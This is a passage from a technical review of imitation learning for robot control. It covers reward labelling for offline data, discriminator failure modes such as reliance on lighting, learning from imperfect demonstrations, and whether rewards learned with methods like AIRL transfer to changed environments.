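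Labelling steps with a reward of 0 worked better than using a learned reward predictor in most of Yu and colleagues' comparisons. They suggest that a predictor sometimes overestimates the reward and the policy learns to favour the steps where this happens, whereas a label of 0 is never too high. These comparisons don't test ORIL, because the predictor was trained on scarce true rewards. On Hopper with a medium dataset, the predictor trailed zero labels by 13 points, but by only 3 when the team doubled the labelled expert data to 20,000 steps.

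### Labelling by distance from a demonstration

Another way to avoid training a reward network is to measure how far each stored step is from a demonstration. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, do this one episode at a time. Let c(s_t, s′_k) be the distance between step t of a stored episode and step k of the demonstration. Their method, OTR, spreads a total weight of 1 equally over the T steps of the episode and the T′ steps of the demonstration, then finds the cheapest way μ\* to move one set of weights onto the other. The reward is the negative cost of moving the step's own share:

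$$r(s_t)=-\sum_{k=1}^{T'}c(s_t,s'_k)\,\mu^*_{t,k}.$$

For example, suppose a stored episode and a demonstration have two steps each. The first stored step is 0.1 from the first demonstrated step and 0.9 from the second, and the second stored step is 0.2 and 0.6 away. The plan with the smallest average distance matches the steps in order. That average is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.35, and the rewards are −0.05 and −0.30. The second stored step is closer to the first demonstrated step, but the first stored step is already matched to it. An episode that stays near the start of a demonstration therefore can't get a high reward at every step.

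Labelling a million steps takes about a minute on one graphics card. Luo and colleagues tested the labels on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, using the algorithm implicit Q-learning (IQL). They gave each method a single demonstration, the episode with the highest true return in the dataset. A "replay" dataset contains all the experience a policy gathered while training to medium level, and a "medium-expert" dataset mixes data from medium and expert policies. The cloning column shows results from cloning the whole dataset.

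| Dataset | Cloning | Zero reward | ORIL | OTR | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 18.1 | 49.3 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 94.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 52.5 | 53.9 | 29.7 | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 42.4 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, replay | 26.0 | 17.7 | 76.3 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 107.5 | 107.5 | 110.6 | 109.3 | 109.6 |
| Total of all nine datasets | 466.7 | 494.9 | 588.5 | 685.5 | 692.4 |

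Training on OTR's rewards gave nearly as high a total score as training on the true rewards, while ORIL fell short mostly on the Hopper datasets. With ten demonstrations, ORIL's total rose to 618 and OTR's to 694. Cloning only the tenth of episodes with the highest true return gave 666, so much of the benefit may come from picking out good episodes.

Luo and colleagues also report that OTR matches true rewards in total score on a set of tasks for a simulated hand, some with human data. The total is weak evidence of a match, because two pen-turning datasets supply 114 of its 122 points and both methods scored close to zero on most of the others.

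*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compared optimal transport with the plain distance to the nearest demonstrated state, on 23 offline datasets and several online tasks. On Hopper replay, the plain distance scored 87.0 and optimal transport 65.6. On Hopper medium-expert, optimal transport scored higher, at 105.5 against 82.7, though the plain distance varied widely between runs. Overall, the paper found that optimal transport adds little when the offline algorithm is strong and well tuned.

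Both rules ignore the order of steps. An arm that lifts the block and puts it down again passes through the same positions as one that only lifts it, and a recording played backwards would earn the same rewards. Dong and colleagues tested a rule that compares each step only with the matching part of the demonstration. Offline, this made a modest difference with one demonstration and a larger difference with several. In online training, agents without any such constraint learned little or nothing. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from October 2026, still presents OTR as the basic method for labelling a stored dataset in this way.

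### Weighting the cloned data

The discriminator can also act on cloning directly. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, skip both the reward and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DWBC, clones the demonstrations and the store together, and the discriminator's output sets how much each recorded step counts. (This Xu is not the Xu of PURL.)

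According to *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023), the discriminator uses the same loss as ORIL but takes two more inputs, the action and the log-probability that the current policy gives to it. A policy that has begun to imitate the expert gives expert-like actions a higher probability, so the log-probability helps indicate where a step came from. Better weights in turn improve the policy.

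Capping the weights can limit the effect of the discriminator's mistakes. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025), a different method with the same initials, weights whole episodes by d/(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output, and caps the result at C. An output of 0.75 gives a weight of 3. In the method's error bound, the term for the discriminator's mistakes is proportional to (1 + C)², so raising the cap from 2 to 10 makes that term about 13 times as large. But a cap that is too low discards real differences between episodes. If 80% of the stored data is bad, the ideal weight never exceeds 5, which suggests setting the cap near 5.

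*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that when demonstrations are few and the stored dataset is large, the discriminator's boundary becomes biased and the weights unreliable, especially early in training. Demonstrations of bad behaviour can supply more information. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) extends DWBC with a second discriminator trained on these demonstrations, and subtracts its output from the first discriminator's.

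Weighted cloning is simpler than ORIL but has no critic. If a stored episode shows the gripper recovering from a position the expert never reached, the discriminator gives the recovery a low weight because it doesn't resemble the expert's behaviour. ORIL's critic can still give it a high value because of the states it leads to. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) also argues that weighting by closeness to the expert wastes good data from other sources, and proposes weighting actions by how much they improve on the current policy.

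### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline agents can do well even when trained on wrong rewards, as with the expert store whose steps were all labelled 0, so it is doubtful how much any of these labels contribute. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023; not the Li of *MURAL*) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They used the true rewards and three wrong versions: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards did better than cloning, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

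Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to staying within the recorded data},$$

where r̃ is whatever reward the labels supply. Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.99. The worst possible return is −100. If the algorithm assumes that anything outside the data is worth −100, no labels can make leaving the data attractive, not even labels that punish every good step.

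Whether staying within the data helps depends on what the data contain. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the longer recordings show better performance, and a policy has to keep the robot upright to stay within the data for long. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall, so that falling took the policy outside the data. When the data come from a near-optimal expert, any policy that stays within them is good, and with wrong rewards all five algorithms reached expert level on such data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

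This effect is broader than the survival bias caused by GAIL's always-positive reward, because even a reversed reward can work. It also does more than behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions without checking whether they lead to states where the recordings end.

The effect disappears where the data contain more than one way to survive. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality, and training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behaviour cloning outside the expert dataset. Wrong rewards also did worse than true rewards on the Hopper and Walker2d replay datasets, which mix many policies. Algorithms differed in how well they tolerated wrong rewards. The two proven to be pessimistic were the most tolerant, IQL was less so, and conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d.

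Results were similar on fifteen manipulation tasks. Each dataset held 10 recordings of a scripted policy and 100 of the same policy with noise, and successful recordings ended with a signal that the task was over. The two pessimistic algorithms, trained with wrong rewards, usually did at least as well as cloning. Cloning was strong on these tasks and often beat offline learning with true rewards. Li and colleagues add that data can be biased against what the user wants, so that even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

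### What a study should compare

A score close to that of true rewards does not show that a learned reward is good, because a constant might have done as well. The basic control is to train the same offline algorithm on the same data with zero, random and reversed rewards, keeping all other settings fixed. Li and colleagues turn the results into a score for the dataset. If J\* is the best achievable return and J_wrong the lowest of the three, the score is

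$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-J_{\text{wrong}},\,0\}}.$$

If J\* is 100, a J_wrong of 20 gives a score of 1.25, and a J_wrong of 95 gives a score of 20. A dataset with a high score is a weak test of a reward, because even the worst labels lead to a result close to the best.

Luo and colleagues did not run all three controls for OTR, but their zero-reward baseline is close to one of them, because only the single demonstration keeps its rewards. On Walker2d medium-expert, cloning and zero rewards both scored 107.5 and true rewards scored 109.6, so rewards made almost no difference. On Hopper replay, zero rewards scored 49.3 and true rewards 94.7. OTR scored 84.8, closing 78% of that gap, so its labels probably caused the improvement there.

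Episodes in ORIL's arm tasks all last 400 steps, so episode length can't explain a difference in scores. On Slide, one of these tasks, the agent scored 214 with the learned reward and 58 with fixed rewards. A run that also gave the demonstrations zero reward would have strengthened this evidence.

The comparison should include behavioural cloning on the demonstrations alone and on the whole dataset, because either can perform better. It should also include a label that is easy to compute, such as the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, which Dong and colleagues found hard to beat offline. Where true rewards are available, usually in simulation, they show how much room there was for improvement.

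A team with a real robot and no true reward can still run the most useful of these controls, which is to train a second policy with every reward label set to zero and test both policies on the same set of trials. If the two policies succeed equally often, the original labels have not improved the policy on that dataset. The same check applies if the labels come from a vision-language success detector instead of a reward network.

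## Finding out whether the discriminator has learned the task

A team can discover that a learned reward adds nothing by training a second policy with every reward set to zero, but they have to examine the discriminator to find out what is wrong with the reward. The discriminator may distinguish the expert from the agent by something unrelated to the task, such as the lighting, or it may have learned the demonstrations faithfully, including their mistakes. Either error can be present before the policy has exploited the reward.

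### How irrelevant features take over

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains that a discriminator tends to rely more on irrelevant features during training because, as the policy improves, the relevant features become less useful for telling its attempts from the demonstrations. In the block-lifting example, with demonstrations in daylight and attempts under lamps, the block's position and the lighting separate the two sets equally well until the arm first succeeds. Once 80 of the 100 attempts succeed, a discriminator that uses only the block's position can classify at most 120 of the 200 recordings correctly, while one that uses the lighting can still classify all 200.

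An image generator can alter every pixel its discriminator sees, but a robot arm can't change the lighting. If the discriminator relies on the lighting, the reward stops depending on what the arm does. If the agent can control the irrelevant feature, the reward can lead it to change that feature instead of doing the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) compares this to a camera operator guided by a classifier of cows and camels. If the classifier relies on the scenery, the operator can get a high score by filming scenery.

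A discriminator can tell the two sets apart without learning the task even when they look alike. Żołna and colleagues had a simulated Sawyer arm lift a red block with two other blocks lying nearby. GAIL's discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 human demonstrations. To confirm this, the team copied the starting positions for the agent's training episodes from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use them to identify the expert. GAIL with early stopping, a heuristic that ends an episode once the agent seems to be succeeding, then did much better.

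They also measured how well an agent performs when its reward contains no information about the task. They gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame 0, as a discriminator that relied entirely on the lighting would. With the demonstrations in the replay buffer, the agent still earned about half the return of their best method on plain lifting, but it learned nothing useful when the extra blocks were present. A moderate return on an easy task is therefore poor evidence that the discriminator has learned the task.

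### Making the discriminator forget the setting

Their remedy is TRAIL, the reversed loss on each episode's first ten frames that ORIL later borrowed for stored data. Those frames can differ only in irrelevant ways. Let G be the usual discriminator objective, the sum of log D over expert frames and log(1 − D) over agent frames. TRAIL maximises

$$G(\text{expert},\text{agent})-\mathbb{1}\big[\text{accuracy}\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\text{early expert},\text{early agent}).$$

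The second term is active only while the discriminator's accuracy on the early frames is at least one half. If the discriminator scores an early expert frame at 0.9 and an early agent frame at 0.1, the second term adds 0.21 to the objective. If it scores both at 0.5, the term adds 1.39, so training favours a discriminator that can't tell the two apart.

TRAIL performed as well as the human demonstrators on four simulated tasks (lifting, stacking, stacking a banana and inserting a block). GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely on insertion. When the researchers changed the colour of the gripper between demonstrations and training, GAIL did worse at lifting than before, while TRAIL did better than the demonstrators.

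The method depends on the early frames showing the irrelevant difference, so it would miss a shadow that appears only when the arm is above the block. Using more frames is not a general solution. The method worked with 1 to 20 frames, but performance declined gradually beyond 20, probably because later frames begin to show the task itself.

### Augmentation, small networks and limited information

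Żołna and colleagues augmented the images, as Xu and Denil did for PURL, and also dropped whole camera views at random. The table gives the best average return, out of a maximum of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods used early stopping.

| Task | GAIL, no augmentation | GAIL, augmented | TRAIL, no augmentation | TRAIL, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 115 | 165 | 165 | 155 |
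| Lift with two extra blocks | 5 | 30 | 10 | 180 |

Either remedy alone was enough for the plain task, but only the combination worked with the extra blocks. Augmentation hides small details, but the discriminator can still memorise the blocks' positions because it has to see where they are.

A smaller discriminator can memorise less. Żołna and colleagues tried a tiny one that received features from a frozen convolutional network with random weights. With early stopping, it beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, but TRAIL was clearly better. Orsini and colleagues found that the discriminator should have fewer hidden units when the demonstrations come from humans. They got their best dropout results by randomly dropping half of the discriminator's inputs and three quarters of its hidden activations. Dropping inputs makes it harder for the discriminator to depend on any single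 one.

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit the information that reaches the discriminator's decision. An encoder turns each observation s into a random code z, drawn from a normal distribution with a learned centre and width, and the classifier sees only the code. Training keeps the average divergence from a standard normal distribution below a limit:

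$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(E(z\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\big]\le I_c.$$

The weight on this constraint rises when the code carries more information than the chosen limit of 0.5 and falls when it carries less. Perfectly separating two equally large sets takes one bit, so this limit rules out perfect separation.

Suppose the code is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for expert observations and −1 for the agent's. The divergence is then ½ × 1², which is exactly the limit. The two sets of codes overlap, so the best classifier is right 84% of the time. An agent observation centred on −1 scores 0.12 instead of 0, and one centred halfway between the sets scores 0.5, so the policy gets credit for partial improvement.

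Peng and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to reproduce motion-capture recordings, with one recording per skill. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians.

| Skill | GAIL | GAIL with gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with gradient penalty | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
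| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by half or more on every task except running. It was also the only method tested that learned to run from a video of a synthetic scene. GAIL and a reward based on the difference between pixels both failed.

These results show that the bottleneck gives the policy a more useful reward, but not that it removes irrelevant features. It limits how much information the discriminator can encode, and encoding the lighting takes very little. Żołna and colleagues argue that general regularisation cannot stop a discriminator from using a systematic difference, and that strong regularisation makes the problem worse when the irrelevant feature is the easier one to learn. In their tests, spectral normalisation did slightly better than GAIL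 but still failed when extra blocks were present. A team that knows which differences are irrelevant should build that knowledge into the training data or the loss.

### A correct ranking and a poor player

A discriminator can pick out a relevant feature and still be of little use as a reward. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, studied Klask, a tabletop game in which each player steers a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. They trained GAIL in simulation for about 5 million steps, then took expert recordings and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0), which showed it had learned that experts stay close to the ball.

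The policy nevertheless drifted passively towards the centre. Its peg fell into a goal in about 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for a cloned policy. It did outscore the clone by 1.36 goals to 1 when they played each other, but these figures come from one trained policy of each kind.

The rank correlation measures the order of the scores but not their size. Over the whole sweep, the log-odds ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, so D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. GAIL's usual formula, −log(1 − D), would turn these into rewards of 0.69 and 0.74. The policy would earn at most 7% more reward per step by moving from the far end of the range to the ball.

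The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second on either axis, while GAIL's policy could go up to 1.0 and commanded exactly 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may have told the two apart by action size alone, though Sohm and colleagues do not claim that the expert's narrow range caused the poor play. Orsini and colleagues suspected something similar with human demonstrations, where the agent had to move at a different speed and the discriminator worked better when it was not given actions.

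The reported accuracy does not fit this explanation well. A rule based only on action size would have classified nearly every one of those steps correctly, but the discriminator was right only 55 to 60% of the time, and its loss was 0.68, barely below the 0.69 expected from guessing. Sohm and colleagues paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on agent data exceeded 75%, which may have kept it too weak to use either feature fully. Repeating the experiment with equal action limits would show whether action size mattered.

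They suggest giving the discriminator several frames instead of one, and using such probes to find terms for a hand-written reward. The probe found closeness to the ball, which was already a term in the reward that trained their expert. That is a useful test of the probe, though finding an unknown term would be stronger evidence. The expert was also limited, winning only 10% of its games against a recreational player.

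### When some demonstrations are poor

A discriminator that ignores the setting completely can still learn the wrong behaviour from bad recordings. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask people to rate some of the recorded steps. The confidence r(s,a) is the probability that a step came from an optimal policy. If α is the share of optimal steps and p the distribution of all the demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the optimal ones:

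$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\,p(s,a).$$

GAIL can therefore imitate the optimal part by weighting each demonstrated step by r/α in the discriminator's loss. If α is one third, a step rated 0.9 counts 2.7 times and a step rated 0.1 counts 0.3 times. The method, 2IWIL, first trains a classifier on the rated steps to predict ratings for the rest.

Errors in the predicted ratings carry over into the weights. A second method, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting ratings. It compares all the demonstrations with a mixture of agent data and poor demonstrations in the proportions α and 1 − α. Both sides then contain the same proportion of poor demonstrations, so they match only if the agent behaves optimally.

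Wu and colleagues mixed equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones, and rated 20% of the steps. Both methods came close to the optimal policy on four simulated tasks and far outperformed GAIL trained on all the data. The gain was smaller on Walker2d. Training with weights on only the rated 20% reached at most about 0.2 of the optimal level there, compared with at least 0.4 on the other tasks, so the ratings probably contained too little information.

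A classifier trained on the demonstration data, rather than a person, supplied all the ratings in these experiments. Both methods tolerated random noise in the ratings on Ant, but this test does not cover systematic errors, such as a human rater consistently preferring showy movements.

*Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) kept the 20% share when it used both methods as baselines. It also included WGAIL, which needs no ratings. WGAIL computes each weight from the discriminator's output and the policy's probability of the demonstrated action, so the weights are misleading when the discriminator is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that WGAIL was the best method on Ant when half the demonstrations were optimal, and about as good as plain GAIL when fewer than a quarter were.

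Their own method, UID, applies positive-unlabelled learning to the demonstrations. It assumes that a share κ of the demonstrations resembles the agent's current behaviour and removes that share from the positive side. The discriminator maximises

$$\min\big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D]-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log D]\big\}+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D)].$$

Suppose half of the demonstrated steps are good and half are poor, κ is 0.5, and 80% of the agent's steps are still poor. The best discriminator under this loss scores good steps at 0.8 and poor ones at 0.2. GAIL's best discriminator would score them at 0.71 and 0.38, so UID pushes the agent more strongly towards the good demonstrations.

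The table compares the returns of GAIL with and without UID, averaged over five runs. The poor demonstrations came either from half-trained policies or from the expert with noise added to its actions.

| Poor demonstrations | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policies | GAIL | 1,179 | 2,159 | 1,873 |
| Half-trained policies | GAIL with UID | 1,674 | 3,276 | 2,482 |
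| Noisy expert | GAIL | 1,797 | 2,758 | 2,786 |
| Noisy expert | GAIL with UID | 2,426 | 3,983 | 3,343 |

UID raised the return by 20% to 52%, and four of the six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. It also did best of five methods on a simulated nut-assembly task with ten human recordings, only three of them good. Treating the agent's data as unlabelled, as PURL does, brought no such benefit, because PURL still counts every demonstration as a success.

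UID's advantage may not last through long training. If the agent in the example improves until 80% of its steps are good, the scores reverse, so poor steps earn 0.8 and good ones earn 0.2. Wang and colleagues prove that UID converges only when the agent reproduces the whole mixture of demonstrations, as GAIL does. They describe this as learning from the best demonstrations first and the others later. A team that wants only the best behaviour would have to stop training before the agent starts learning from the others.

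### A fault in every demonstration

All these methods choose among recorded steps, so they need some recordings without the fault. If every operator pauses for a second above the block, any weighting of the demonstrations still includes the pause. Giving all the demonstrations low ratings doesn't help either. If every step gets a confidence of 0.1, then α is also 0.1, every weight is 1, and 2IWIL becomes ordinary GAIL.

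In the recordings, a habit that every demonstrator shares looks the same as a requirement of the task. If everyone pauses, for example, the pause might be a habit, or it might be there to let the camera focus. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the demonstrations, such as a measure of task success or a person's comparison of attempts with and without the pause.

The agent may still avoid a shared fault that doesn't show in the discriminator's input. TRAIL scores single frames, which don't show speed, and its return counts every step on which the block is lifted. Its agents probably beat the human demonstrators by lifting sooner. Leaving speed out of the discriminator's input would be a mistake, however, in a task where moving slowly matters.

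### Four checks on a trained discriminator

The easiest check is to set some demonstrations aside before training. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 extra demonstrations for the task with two additional blocks. GAIL's discriminator, even with early stopping, scored its training demonstrations close to 1 and the new ones below 0.5, which means it had memorised the recordings. Xu and Denil's overfitting curves for PURL showed the same pattern. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores. But similar scores rule out only memorisation. If all the recordings were made on the same sunny afternoon, a discriminator that relies on daylight will still pass the check, so it is better to record the extra demonstrations on another day.

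Scoring known failures tests whether the discriminator responds to the outcome. A person can steer the arm through several failed lifts in the same place and light as the demonstrations. If these score as high as successful lifts, the discriminator is responding to the setting or the approach. Low scores are encouraging only if the failures are near misses, since random arm movements are easy to reject. The same check can expose poor demonstrations. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GAIL's discriminator accepted most of the poor recordings along with the good ones.

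Varying one feature at a time then shows what the score depends on. For the block, a team could change its height, the brightness of the image and the size of the action, and record how much D's score changes in each case. If the score barely changes with height, the discriminator has not learned the task. If it changes in the right direction but only slightly, as in Klask, the reward may be too weak to learn from. If brightness affects the score more than height does, the discriminator relies mainly on the lighting. The other features should stay within values that occur in the data, because scores for impossible combinations mean little.

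With images, a saliency map can suggest which features to vary, because it marks the pixels that the score is most sensitive to. In Peng and colleagues' video experiment, the bottleneck discriminator's map highlighted patches around the running figure, while GAIL's map had less structure. A map shows where the discriminator is sensitive, but not whether it responds to the right features there.

The most direct way to test whether the discriminator relies on the setting is to record successful and failed lifts under both kinds of lighting and compare the four average scores. The figures below are invented to show a bad result.

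| Outcome | Demonstration lighting | Agent lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Successful lift | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Failed lift | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Changing the lighting moves the discriminator's score by 0.85, while changing the outcome moves it by 0.05. If the discriminator had learned the task, its score would depend much more on the outcome than on the lighting.

In a related experiment in *SeMAIL* (2023), a simulated cheetah learned to run in front of video backgrounds that differed from those in the expert's recordings. The discriminator in V-MAIL, an earlier method, used the whole image and gave the agent almost no positive signal. SeMAIL separates the cheetah's body from the background before applying its discriminator, whose score was close to 0.5. Such a score could mean that the agent runs like the expert or that the discriminator can't tell good running from bad, so the swap needs failed attempts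 as well as successful ones.

If the swap shows that the discriminator depends on lighting, the simplest fix is to collect new agent attempts under the demonstration lighting and retrain. Lighting then no longer identifies the expert, just as copying the starting positions removed the clue in Żołna and colleagues' experiment.

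## Reusing a learned reward in a changed environment

A discriminator whose output depends on the block and not on the lighting may still be useless once something in the room changes. Suppose a team bolts a barrier to the table, so the arm has to reach the block from the other side. The old policy's movements no longer work, but the task is the same. The team wants to train a new policy on the existing reward instead of recording new demonstrations.

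A GAIL discriminator is poorly suited to reuse in a changed environment. By the end of training its output is close to 0.5 everywhere, and a copy saved earlier gives higher scores to whatever the policy at that point did less often than the demonstrator.

### One corridor, two rewards

Better training alone would not solve the problem, because the same demonstrations fit many rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of rewards that share a best policy. Give every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

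$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, the added rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. Engineers use this *potential-based shaping* to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues also showed that without more knowledge of the environment, a designer cannot be sure that any other added reward will preserve the best policy.

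As an example, suppose a corridor has three cells and a room at the right-hand end. The agent starts in the middle cell, moves left or right, and gets a reward of 1 on entering the room, which ends the episode. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is. With a discount of 0.9, the best returns from the right, middle and left cells are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Using these as potentials, with 0 for the room, gives the following shaped rewards.

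| Cell | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.08 | 0 |
| Middle | −0.17 | 0 |
| Right | −0.19 | 0 |

The best policy under either reward is to walk right, so a recording of it fits both equally well. Suppose a builder then moves the door to the left-hand end. Under the original reward, the best policy is now to turn left, for a return of 0.9. Under the rewards in the table, going left gives a return of −0.24, while walking right and pushing against the wall forever gives a return of 0.

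The table fails because it reflects where each move used to lead. If the program recomputed the shaping from the cell the agent actually reaches, the agent would lose 0.1 per step by pushing against the wall, and going left would again be best.

### Splitting the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to recover a reward that survives such changes. Its log-odds formula has already appeared, but its discriminator also has a special form, which VICE shares:

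$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Training adjusts only f. When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but this now requires f to equal log π_E(a|s). If the expert picks one action 95% of the time and another 5%, f is −0.05 for the first and −3.0 for the second, so f still distinguishes the two actions when D no longer does.

An unrestricted f would still transfer badly. At the optimum it equals the expert's *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of the state, and the corridor table is a table of advantages. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

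$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

Here h can absorb the shaping, and g is the reward to reuse. In a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, g and h provably recover the true reward and the value function, respectively, each up to a constant.

The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it can bring back termination bias. Adding 0.2 to the reward at every step in the corridor makes wandering forever worth 2, while going straight to the room is worth 1.28.

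The proof also needs a *decomposability condition*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links must connect every state to every other. On a checkerboard where the agent must step to a neighbouring square each turn, squares link only to squares of the same colour, so the condition fails. Every route alternates colours, so a bonus of 1 on every white square affects no decision, and g may contain such a bonus without any sign of it in the demonstrations. In a new environment where the agent can stand still, a policy trained on g might stay on a white square.

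### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues learned rewards in one environment and used them to train new policies in another. In the first test, a point moving through a maze had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

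| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward from states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward from states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, moved without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward did almost as well as the true one in the maze. The reward that included actions led the agent back to its old path, which was now blocked. On the ant, the state-only reward produced a new gait, in which the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what the true reward achieved. The GAIL row shows only that the old behaviour no longer works, not what a policy trained on GAIL's reward would have done.

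Leaving actions out of the reward lowers performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with actions and 892 without them, compared with 1,811 for the expert. A state-only reward also can't represent a true preference about actions, such as using little force.

### What a second environment adds

How much can demonstrations determine in principle? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another. But even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves the value function open. For any function v(s), exactly one reward produces the expert's policy with v as its value:

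$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]+v(s),$$

where λ is the weight of the bonus. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers and the policy reveals n(k − 1), which leaves n free. In the corridor, that is one unknown per cell. Setting v to 0 and λ to 1 gives log π_E, the f that AIRL would learn without the split.

Demonstrations in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. If the expert turns left once the door has moved, the corridor table can't explain the turn. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already shown that a learner free to choose any environment needs only a few. A learner does not always need to recover the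 reward fully. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) could train optimal policies for new winds in a grid world, even though they could not identify the reward from experts in several other winds.

These theorems assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite set of recordings, two environments can meet the theorem's condition and still be too similar in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the true reward is 1 in one and 0 in the other. In both training environments the actions have almost no effect on the next state, so the experts act almost at random. The true reward with its sign reversed explains this behaviour nearly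 as well. In a third environment, where actions do matter, the reversed reward leads to a policy far from the best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are, and prove that a reward from one environment can transfer to slightly changed dynamics.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested how much using several environments helps in practice. The researchers generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and retrained a policy on the learned reward in each of 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best return, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, all ten training environments differ from one another to a similar degree, while in the "unevenly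 varied" sets, some are alike and others are very different.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, chosen from ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |

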